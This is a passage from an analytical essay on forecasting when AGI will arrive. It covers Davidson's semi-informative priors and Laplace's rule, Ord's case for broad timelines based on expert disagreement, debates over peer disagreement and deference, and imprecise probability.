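Eighteen months of progress is weak evidence about a date that may be decades away. But if these errors persist, company leaders would need to move their dates later, as Yudkowsky habitually does because events run slower than expected, and superforecasters would need to move theirs earlier.

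## The case for a prior built from a little information

Even a forecaster who trusts no model of AI progress knows that researchers have tried for decades to build AGI without success, and knows something about how long other ambitious projects took. Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, as Cotra did, turned those facts into a timeline distribution in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). His report is the most developed attempt to work out what someone who knows very little about AI should expect. His definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work.

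Davidson asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anybody has built AGI. They never hear about chess programs or language models, or what AI researchers expect. He asked what probabilities this person, in 2021, should assign to possible arrival dates for AGI. The answer could serve as the fallback distribution that Humbali's argument needed but lacked.

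### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. To express complete ignorance about p, he assumed every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

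For AGI the trials are years, and all of them have failed. If p were known, the chance of m failures in a row would be (1 − p)^m. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(m + 1). The chance that the next n years also fail, given that N already have, is the chance of N + n failures divided by the chance of N failures, or (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). So:

P(AGI within the next n years) = n / (N + n + 1)

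The 65 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, and there are 16 years from 2021 to 2036. The rule therefore gives a 16/82, or 19.5%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson counted 64 years without AGI and rounded his answer to 20%.

The rule is too optimistic at the start. With no failures yet, somebody who applied it at Dartmouth would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years, although very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

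The 65 years of failure have corrected only part of this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, those years of failure are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but a sensible person would have had doubts before the work began. Davidson's example is a new building that has stood for a month. Applied day by day, the rule gives about an even chance that the building will come down within another month, which is clearly wrong given how long buildings usually last.

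The rule's early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, it gives an 83% chance of AGI within the first ten years of AI research, and with monthly trials it gives 99%. "Complete ignorance" has no single meaning here, because treating every yearly chance as equally likely is a different assumption from treating every monthly chance that way. By 2021 trial length made little difference, and monthly trials would give a 19.7% chance by 2036, compared with 19.5% for yearly trials.

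### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but changed the starting assumption. Laplace's rule works as if the observer had already seen two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the share of successes among all trials, real and imaginary, which is 1 in 67 after 65 real failures. A forecaster who wants a lower starting chance can add imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, the chance is 1 in 300 for the first year and 1 in 365 for the year after 65 real failures.

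If the first trial has a 1 in K chance, the formula becomes:

P(AGI within the next n years) = n / (K − 1 + N + n)

Setting K to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 300 gives 16/(299 + 65 + 16), or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. The 65 failures have much less effect on this forecast because the forecaster thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries. Davidson compares two travellers who arrive in an unfamiliar country and see ten dry days. A traveller who began with a 1 in 2 chance of rain on any given day should now lower it to 1 in 12, while one who began with 1 in 50 should lower it only to 1 in 60.

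He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. Under his framework, anyone whose probability for 2036 was far below 5% must have relied mainly on a belief, held before the research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A forecaster can also vary the number of imaginary successes, which determines how firmly they hold their starting view. Suppose the starting chance is 1 in 100 and 50 years of failure follow. The chance falls to 1 in 150 with one imaginary success, 1 in 600 with a tenth of a success, and only 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson found both extremes unreasonable and preferred values between a half and one. This choice matters little when the starting chance is low. At 1 in 300, using half a success instead of one changes the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

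Laplace's prior contains less information than the other prior and gives earlier dates. Calculated from the start of 2021, its median is the end of 2086, while the median with a 1 in 300 starting chance is the end of 2384. A forecaster who discards what they know about how long research projects take therefore assigns almost five times the probability to AGI by 2036. This contradicts Humbali's assumption that a person who knows less should expect AGI later.

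### The evidence for 1 in 300

The starting chance matters more than any other input, and Davidson estimated it from reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. He used these four:

| Comparison | What he drew from it | Implied first-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 as a cautious estimate; 1 in 50 as an optimistic one | Most informative |
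| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Few of them are likely to arrive in any one decade | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

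The eleven successes took a median of 75 years, which alone would suggest a starting chance of about 1 in 76. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than anything on it. Davidson's cautious estimate of 1 in 300 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century of the start of research. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

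Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but he described all of these arguments as fairly weak and thought that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His optimistic estimate of 1 in 50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and his lower limit of 1 in 3,000 gives 0.5%, a more than twentyfold difference from the same evidence and formula. He has also acknowledged that he may have chosen a low range partly because he knew that nobody had built AGI. If so, his method counts the years of failure twice, and his figures are too low.

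He became less willing to trust priors that rest on simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and he advises forecasters to base theirs on reference classes wherever they can. This is close to the opposite of Humbali's advice, and he took the problem of ignorance about AGI more seriously than Humbali did.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for a field that has grown as quickly as AI. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial, one of which is each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI.

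He chose the starting chance so that, if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, the forecast would match the one based on calendar years. But he estimated from the number of published papers that AI research actually grew about 11% a year. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. The 65 failed years therefore count as 161 years of 4.3% growth and the 16 years ahead count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 161 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds both failures and future attempts, but at this starting chance the added attempts raise the forecast more than the added failures lower it.

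Davidson considered giving every researcher-year the same chance of success. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, that would put most of the probability into a fairly short period. It would also leave the forecaster just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of growing effort had failed. He rejected this approach because he was unsure of the required effort by several orders of magnitude. He chose instead to measure effort in percentage increases because this spreads the probability widely, which seemed to him to fit how little he knew. The width of his distribution is therefore partly an assumption.

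His other kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computation that developers put into their largest AI system. That computation has grown enormously, since its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. To set the starting chance, he assumed that doubling all past research effort was worth about five doublings of computation, an estimate based on progress on one image-recognition test. His central figure was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting trials only when computers become powerful enough to rival a brain.

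| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Trials are 1% increases in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Trials are 1% increases in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the clock around 2000 instead of 1956, which removes most of the failures from the count.

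### Weighting the versions

Davidson combined these versions in a mixture, then adjusted their weights for the fact that AGI had not arrived, as Bayesian model averaging requires. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to starting chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. The 1 in 10 version loses the most weight because it made AGI very likely by then. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% under the original weights.

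Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. In that case, a forecaster who starts out thinking AGI is much easier can end up slightly more doubtful that it will arrive soon. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1 in 10 chance that it arrives in the first year. The long failure to build AGI then raises the probability that it is impossible to 67%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is only 5.9%. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 100, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Davidson took this as another reason to avoid high starting chances.

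For his central estimate, he gave initial weights of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, and put 85% on counting trials from 1956. This gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious choices give 1% and 5%, and more aggressive ones 18% and 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, also gives about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. The cumulative probability reaches 10% in about 2044, and the median falls after 2100.

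This distribution is even broader than Cotra's. Its cumulative probability never reaches 90%, because Davidson put 10% on AGI being impossible and the failures so far could only raise that share. The 80% interval begins around 2044 and has no upper bound. But it is still a confident forecast about the near future, with a 92% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2036. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the next fifteen years therefore gets a fairly definite answer, which depends mainly on the starting chance of 1 in 300.

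### What the reviewers objected to

The basic version of the model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1956 than in any later year. Davidson admits that this is unrealistic, because AGI presumably requires many advances that build on each other. He discusses the problem at most length in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report. One remedy is to start the model at a later date, when success had become at least conceivable.

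He also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, each of unknown difficulty. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI is tiny at first and overtakes the basic model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two chances stay within a factor of about two of each other, provided both models give the same chance of success in the first century. They stay close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and there may be only one.

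A forecaster who knew how many steps remained could get a very different answer. Under Laplace's rule with 64 failed years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one step remains. If three independent steps remain, all three must succeed within 16 years, and the chance falls to 0.8%.

Another reviewer was uncomfortable with representing this much uncertainty as a single probability. A person who knows that a coin is fair and one who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads 50%, though one knows much more than the other. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted distributions and choose actions that avoid serious regret. He also suspected that ten clever people could think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research. He asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his range.

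Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out important considerations and described it as one perspective among several. He said he had started with the simplest analysis, and gave an example of how the reviewer's approach could change a decision. Suppose investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Five distributions have equal weight, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the most they could regret investing is 1, and the most they could regret not investing is 2, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret invests. Averaging the five distributions into one rules out this second method, because the average doesn't record how much they differed.

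The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting good mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Davidson's published report does list its main inputs in a table in the summary, but Davidson acknowledges that several of them, including the weights on the different kinds of trial, come from intuition.

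A commenter on a forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, made a more basic objection. The commenter argued that the prior is useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability or treat it as a guide to later trials. Davidson could have described the same forecast without mentioning a first trial, because he chose his starting chance by asking how likely success was over 50 or 100 years. His 1 in 300 is just another way to express a 25% chance in the first century. That is a good answer to part of the objection. The harder part is whether anyone can give a sensible probability for that century, and Davidson has only the reference classes to support his.

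It isn't clear how well this method works in general. Davidson suggested testing its forecasts on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work. Epoch AI regards the choice of reference classes and the increases from counting effort as the most important parts of the framework.

### What later evidence does to the prior

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI itself. The person in isolation can't compare machines with brains or extrapolate from what current systems can do. They can't even use the weakness of today's systems to rule out AGI next year. Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high in 2021. He suggested that a reader who could see that AGI was not imminent should extend the list of failures, and calculated that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

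That condition has since been met, but the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen mostly because less time remains. In the simplest version, with a starting chance of 1 in 300, it falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16. The years from 2021 to 2025 passing without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 370.

Five years of AI progress thus enter the calculation as five more failures. The effort-based versions also include growth in research and computation, but none includes what the new systems can do. Todd found that superforecasters, and to a lesser extent AI experts, had underestimated recent progress, which gives even someone who accepts Davidson's prior a reason to raise his figure. The evidence Davidson left out supported a lower near-term probability in 2021, but it may well support a higher one now.

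Davidson intended people to update his prior in this way, but the result still depends a lot on the starting point. Suppose recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, his central estimate of 8% becomes 47%, his cautious 1% becomes 9%, and his aggressive 18% becomes 69%. If the progress were a hundred times as likely, the three figures would be 90%, 50% and 96%. Both factors are illustrations, and people who follow AI closely disagree about the true value.

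They would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's effort-based versions already include the rapid growth in AI research, and he notes that this growth is a sign that earlier work went well. A forecaster who starts from those versions and then raises the probability again because so many people have joined the field is counting that growth twice. Evidence that the systems' abilities have improved raises this problem less directly, but much of the improvement came from the same growth in researchers and computation.

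## The case for breadth from expert disagreement

Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI researchers expect. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 paper on flawed risk estimates, bases his case for breadth on that information. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, he observes that informed people still disagree about the date after years of argument, and he doubts that anything will settle the matter before AGI is almost here. He concludes that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He wants people to prepare for late arrivals as well as early ones, but his argument for breadth doesn't depend on that advice.

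Ord thinks people with narrow distributions assume too much, because they have to believe that informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Between epistemic peers, who are equally well informed and reason equally well, the other person sees it more clearly half the time.

The example of Ines and Oskar shows how demanding the assumption is. Ines gives an 80% probability to the eleven years in her interval, and Oskar gives them 27.5%. If Ines thinks his forecast is as likely as hers to be the better one, her probability for those years should fall to about 54%. To keep it at 75%, she has to put the chance that his forecast is better below 10%.

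Ord's other reason is that many of the experts hold broad distributions themselves, including some the public regards as sure that AGI is close.

### What the experts' distributions look like

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo's median for an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A commenter on the essay added that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, runs from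 2027 to 2195.

Ord then overlays three 2023 forecasts of when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Their medians differed greatly, but each distribution was broad and they overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

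The three curves look to Ord like one shape, stretched by different amounts. Each rises quickly to an early peak and then falls away slowly over many decades. He doesn't derive the shape, but there is a fairly simple explanation for it. AGI can't arrive in the past, so the early side of the curve has little room, while delays have no obvious limit. People who forecast a waiting time also tend to be unsure of it by a multiple, such as half or double, more than by a fixed number of years. Ord's own distribution is close to Kokotajlo's with the waiting times tripled:

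| Years from 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1 | 4 | more than 25 |
| Kokotajlo, tripled | 3 | 12 | more than 75 |
| Ord | 3 | 12 | 100 |

Ord is forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) introduces an interview from August in which Ord kept that date but said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. So people can agree on the shape of the distribution and still disagree by decades about the date, because the shape doesn't determine the time scale.

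Larger groups also produce a wide spread of dates. In a 2023 collection of leading estimates by Epoch AI, every distribution has an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Individual answers varied widely, and the combined forecasts have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries.

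Some experts are much more definite. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ord's argument from peers is aimed at forecasts like that one. Under the same argument, Kokotajlo would need to change his forecast much less, because he already gives late dates substantial probability.

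Ord imagines a policy maker who hears Kokotajlo's numbers and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come. Ord calls this a pretty good summary of both their views, though he admits that it understates how much information their distributions contain. For instance, Ord's own distribution gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

### Two views of peer disagreement

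Philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about what to do when a peer disagrees. In the standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are good at arithmetic and looked carefully at the bill, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. According to the equal weight view, each friend should now think the two answers are equally likely, because the fact that an answer is their own isn't evidence about the bill. Ord's remark that peers see more clearly half the time applies this view to AGI.

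According to the steadfast view, a person may sometimes stand by their own reasoning when others disagree. Suppose two friends work out a share of a bill and get different answers, and the one who got $43 made no mistake. The figures on the bill support $43 despite the other friend's error, so splitting the difference would make the friend who reasoned well give up a correct answer. Steadfast philosophers add that capable people also dispute the equal weight view, so its supporters should, by their own rule, hold it with only modest confidence.

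A disagreement can also be a sign that the other person isn't a peer on this occasion. If two friends are splitting the bill for two pizzas and one says they each owe $450, the other won't average their answers. Defenders of equal weight accept this, but they want the reason for discounting a peer to be independent of the disputed reasoning, as common sense about pizza prices is. Ines can fairly discount Oskar's forecast if he has a poor record of predicting AI progress, but not because he expects AGI late, since that is what they disagree about.

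Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior and follow Bayes' rule must assign an event the same probability if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Kokotajlo and Erdil have known each other's forecasts for years and still differ. They may have started from different priors, or at least one of them may be misjudging the evidence. An onlooker who can't tell which is the case has a fair reason to spread probability over both forecasts.

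But giving both views equal weight doesn't always broaden a forecaster's distribution. If Ines and Oskar each adopt the average of their two distributions, they end up with a median at the end of 2036 and an 80% interval of about 29 years, from September 2029 to the end of 2058. Ines's interval almost triples from 11 years, while Oskar's shrinks from 32 years and his median moves ten years earlier. Ord describes the expert community's distribution as even broader than those of the individual experts, but an average can be narrower than the broadest distribution that goes into it.

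Averaging peers' forecasts isn't always right when they have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50% that AGI will arrive by 2040, and each then finds separate evidence that raises this to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9. Ord stresses that the experts come from different fields and have different evidence. Where their conclusions agree, their different evidence is a reason to be *more* confident than any one of them. Averaging makes most sense when experts have seen much the same evidence and disagree about how to read it, which is probably true of much of the dispute over AGI.

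### Whose opinions count

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over one's own, or instead of forming one. *Epistemic deference*, a short essay on a personal site, distinguishes this from modesty. A modest person averages the views of the people around them, while a deferential person may pick one person and follow them. Ord recommends something closer to modesty. Either way, a forecaster has to decide whose views to use.

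In their last dispute in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali tells Eliezer to move his forecast toward what other people think. Eliezer asks whether that means the person on the street, in which case he would have to poll everybody on Earth and not just people in rich countries. Humbali is horrified, because he means his own circle. He says he has already adjusted his own forecast toward acquaintances of slightly higher status, whom he calls "credible". Their opinions happened to be split about evenly on either side of his, so his median barely moved. Nearly all of them are on one side of Eliezer's, so Humbali concludes that Eliezer has to move.

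People choose friends who think somewhat as they do, and friends influence each other, so most people's views will fall near the middle of their own circle's. When staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew up their own AGI forecasts in 2017, five of the eight medians reported afterwards fell between 2032 and 2035. The other three were 2024, 2054 and 2079. The cluster could reflect good shared evidence or these social effects, and an outsider who averaged the eight medians couldn't have told which.

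Ord draws on a much wider group than Humbali does, including company heads, sceptics of short timelines, a public forecasting site and thousands of researchers. Humbali singles out Open Philanthropy, which, as Eliezer points out, hasn't always existed, whereas Ord doesn't tell anyone to move toward a particular institution. But Ord has to decide how much weight each person gets, and he gives no method for this in the essay. Averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gives a third of the weight to each of three people who took part in the same debate, and none to the surveyed researchers.

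### How far to defer to one person

Eliezer also rejects the idea that Humbali is his peer. He says he noticed at sixteen that AGI would be a big deal, many years before others did, and tells Humbali that "your existence alone is not an argument unto me".

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined this kind of claim to authority in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The paper is about Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone, but much of its evidence concerns dates. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about twenty, guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small group that would find a few deep insights and build a self-improving AI in a basement,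 with little computing power. Garfinkel argued that recent progress, which has needed enormous amounts of computation, is evidence against that scenario.

Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples. Yudkowsky concedes some of this in his dialogue, where the character Eliezer recalls spray-painting a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005".

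In the discussion under *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the conclusion didn't follow. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deferring to such a person is valuable mainly for learning which ideas to take seriously, and much less for copying their probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that this suits people who do research, but that somebody deciding today how to divide money between AI and biological risks needs an actual probability.

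Garfinkel later accepted that his post hadn't properly supported its central claim, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his head start. He still held that being early doesn't make a person reliable. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, and may have been early only because they were too confident given the evidence. This weakens Yudkowsky's appeal to what he saw at sixteen but doesn't refute him, since he could be overconfident about dates and still have better reasons for thinking Cotra's too late than she has for defending them.

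Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, proposed combining the advice that each worldview gives, not its probabilities. A commenter replied that a worldview usually includes strong claims about a few matters and hardly any about the rest. This matters for Ord's averages because a forecaster with a detailed model of the next five years still has to put the remaining probability somewhere, and the slow decline in their distribution after 2040 may be little more than a way of doing so. Three experts with such tails would seem to agree about the 2050s, though perhaps none of them has studied that period closely.

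### Forecasts that already contain other forecasts

Ord uses both the disagreement between experts and the breadth of their individual distributions. These overlap if the experts have already widened their forecasts to account for one another's views. Suppose Ines publishes the average of her distribution and Oskar's, while Oskar doesn't change his. Someone who then averages the two published forecasts unknowingly gives Oskar's original view three quarters of the weight and Ines's one quarter.

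One of Ord's commenters tries to avoid this by giving probabilities based mostly on his own reasoning, before any deference to others. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He says deference makes his distribution a bit wider and his median correspondingly later, but also raises his probability of very early dates. He doubts that either change matters much.

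The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to say where their numbers come from, and gives "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" as an example of an honest answer. Ajeya Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to engineers at two AI safety organisations, who have more hands-on experience of current systems. People who deferred to her may be following those engineers' views without knowing it. If twenty forecasts trace back to five people, they contain about as much information as five forecasts.

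### Disagreement about different events

Ord's readers also asked what event the distributions refer to. Ord gives several examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Two commenters replied that these could come at quite different times. One thought the ability to take over could plausibly arrive years after the other two, and said he would need three separate distributions.

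Combining forecasts of different events produces a broad distribution even if nobody disagrees. If everyone expected mass unemployment in 2035 and AI able to take over in 2045, but some forecasters used "AGI" for the first and others for the second, their AGI dates would differ by ten years. Ord's examples mix events in this way. Kokotajlo forecasts expert-level performance at cognitive tasks, the surveyed researchers were asked about every task, and Ord himself forecasts a transformed world. He replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, and that a measurable one, such as AI doing 99% of remote jobs, leads people to argue about the last 1%.

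Differing definitions can't explain the disagreement among the 2023 forecasts, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were answering the same question. They probably do explain some of the breadth in Ord's wider collection, though, and a forecaster who specified one event in advance could reasonably give a narrower distribution.

### Whether Ord repeats Humbali's mistake

Humbali argues from doubt alone for the broadest distribution he can defend, while Ord starts with particular people who have models and reasons and arrives at a distribution that covers their views. These experts' forecasts can serve as a fallback, as Davidson's prior can, and adopting it makes Ines's forecast later and Oskar's earlier. The adjustment is limited because nobody in Ord's collection has a median 50,000 years away. Asking Ines again whether she might be wrong gives her no reason to adjust further unless she learns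 of an expert she hasn't counted.

Ord first recommends a broad distribution for "most of us", but later writes that he thinks everyone should have one of roughly this shape. The second claim is weaker, because Yudkowsky's reply to Humbali, that somebody else is allowed to be less ignorant, applies to it. An engineer who has seen strong unpublished results may be justified in a much narrower forecast than Ord's. Onlookers can't easily tell that engineer from someone who is confident but mistaken, as Yudkowsky's predictions from 1999 and 2001 illustrate, so Ord's advice remains sound for them. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* notes that deferring is easy when experts agree, which they don't here, but that reasoning purely from first principles often goes worse.

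The experts may also be wrong together. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five, and the surveyed researchers shortened their timelines by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Disagreement at any one time doesn't measure errors that everybody shares, so a distribution that accounts for those errors might have to be wider than the average of the experts' distributions.

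Ord's argument would not always support a broad distribution. If Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all settled next year on narrow distributions around 2035, the argument would imply that even onlookers who had learned nothing else about AI should narrow theirs too.

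## The case against any single distribution, and planning without one

Humbali, Davidson and Ord disagree about which distribution someone who knows little about AGI should hold, but they all expect that person to settle on one. Many philosophers and statisticians instead think that someone who knows little enough about a question shouldn't settle on any single distribution, narrow or broad.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A roulette player faces risk, while a company launching a product unlike any earlier one faces uncertainty.

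Many people treat known and unknown odds differently, as a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 illustrates. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because anyone who thinks red more likely than blue must also think "red or yellow" more likely than "blue or yellow". The player knows the odds in both preferred bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments have found the pattern less often than researchers expected, and that some players may suspect the person offering the bet of rigging it.

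### A set of distributions

People who think these choices are reasonable usually represent the player's beliefs with imprecise probability, which uses a set of distributions instead of one. A common picture is a committee in which each member holds one complete distribution, and the player believes only what all the members agree on.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 Ines can't choose between her own forecast, Oskar's, and that of a third person, Mei. Mei relies on Davidson's central estimate, which, given no AGI before 2027, implies roughly a 4% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

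| | AGI by the end of 2031 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 25% | 75% |
| Oskar | 12.5% | 25% |
| Mei | 2% | 4% |
| Equal mixture | 13% | 35% |
| Set | 2% to 25% | 4% to 75% |

If Ines mixes the three forecasts equally, she gives AGI a 35% chance within ten years. If she keeps them as a set, her answer is "somewhere between 4% and 75%", and she doesn't think the middle of that range is more likely to be right than the ends. All three forecasters think AGI is at least as likely to arrive in 2032–2036 as in 2027–2031, so Ines can believe that too, even though the range alone doesn't imply it.

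When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee applies Bayes' rule separately. Suppose researchers publish a result that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Ines's original probability of arrival by 2036 rises from 75% to 92%, Oskar's from 25% to 57% and Mei's from 4% to 14%. Every member now thinks arrival by 2036 is more likely, but the range of their probabilities is no narrower.

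### The case for the set

The main argument for imprecise probability is that even a very broad distribution assigns exact probabilities. Oskar spreads his probability evenly over forty years because he doesn't know when AGI will come. This commits him to a chance of exactly 12.5% that it arrives by the end of 2031, though nothing he knows favours 12.5% over 9% or 16%. On the standard theory of rational choice, he should pay up to $12.50, but no more, for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by then.

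Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) illustrates the problem, although it ultimately defends exact probabilities. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks arbitrary, and more computing power or intelligence wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin to fix a number. John Maynard Keynes thought the same of the price of copper twenty years ahead and of when a new invention would become obsolete. For such matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability".

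The maximum-entropy distribution expresses having no opinion tolerably well for a coin, which has two sides, but for the bag it depends on how the observer lists the possibilities. Listing "toothpaste or something else" gives toothpaste a probability of a half, and listing "toothpaste, a jellyfish or something else" gives it a third. This is a problem for somebody who replies that a single distribution can already express having no opinion.

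A better reply is that a single distribution does reflect how much evidence lies behind it, through how much it changes in response to new evidence. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss both to a coin that nobody has tossed and to one that has landed heads 50 times in 100. After one more head, the chance rises to 67% for the untried coin but only to 50.5% for the other. Davidson's imaginary trials likewise determine how much his forecasts respond to new evidence. A person can therefore hold a single distribution for AGI and still show how little they know, by changing it readily. But this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, or declining to bet on the untried one at any odds, and defenders of imprecise probability think that both are reasonable.

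### Ignorance that evidence can't reduce

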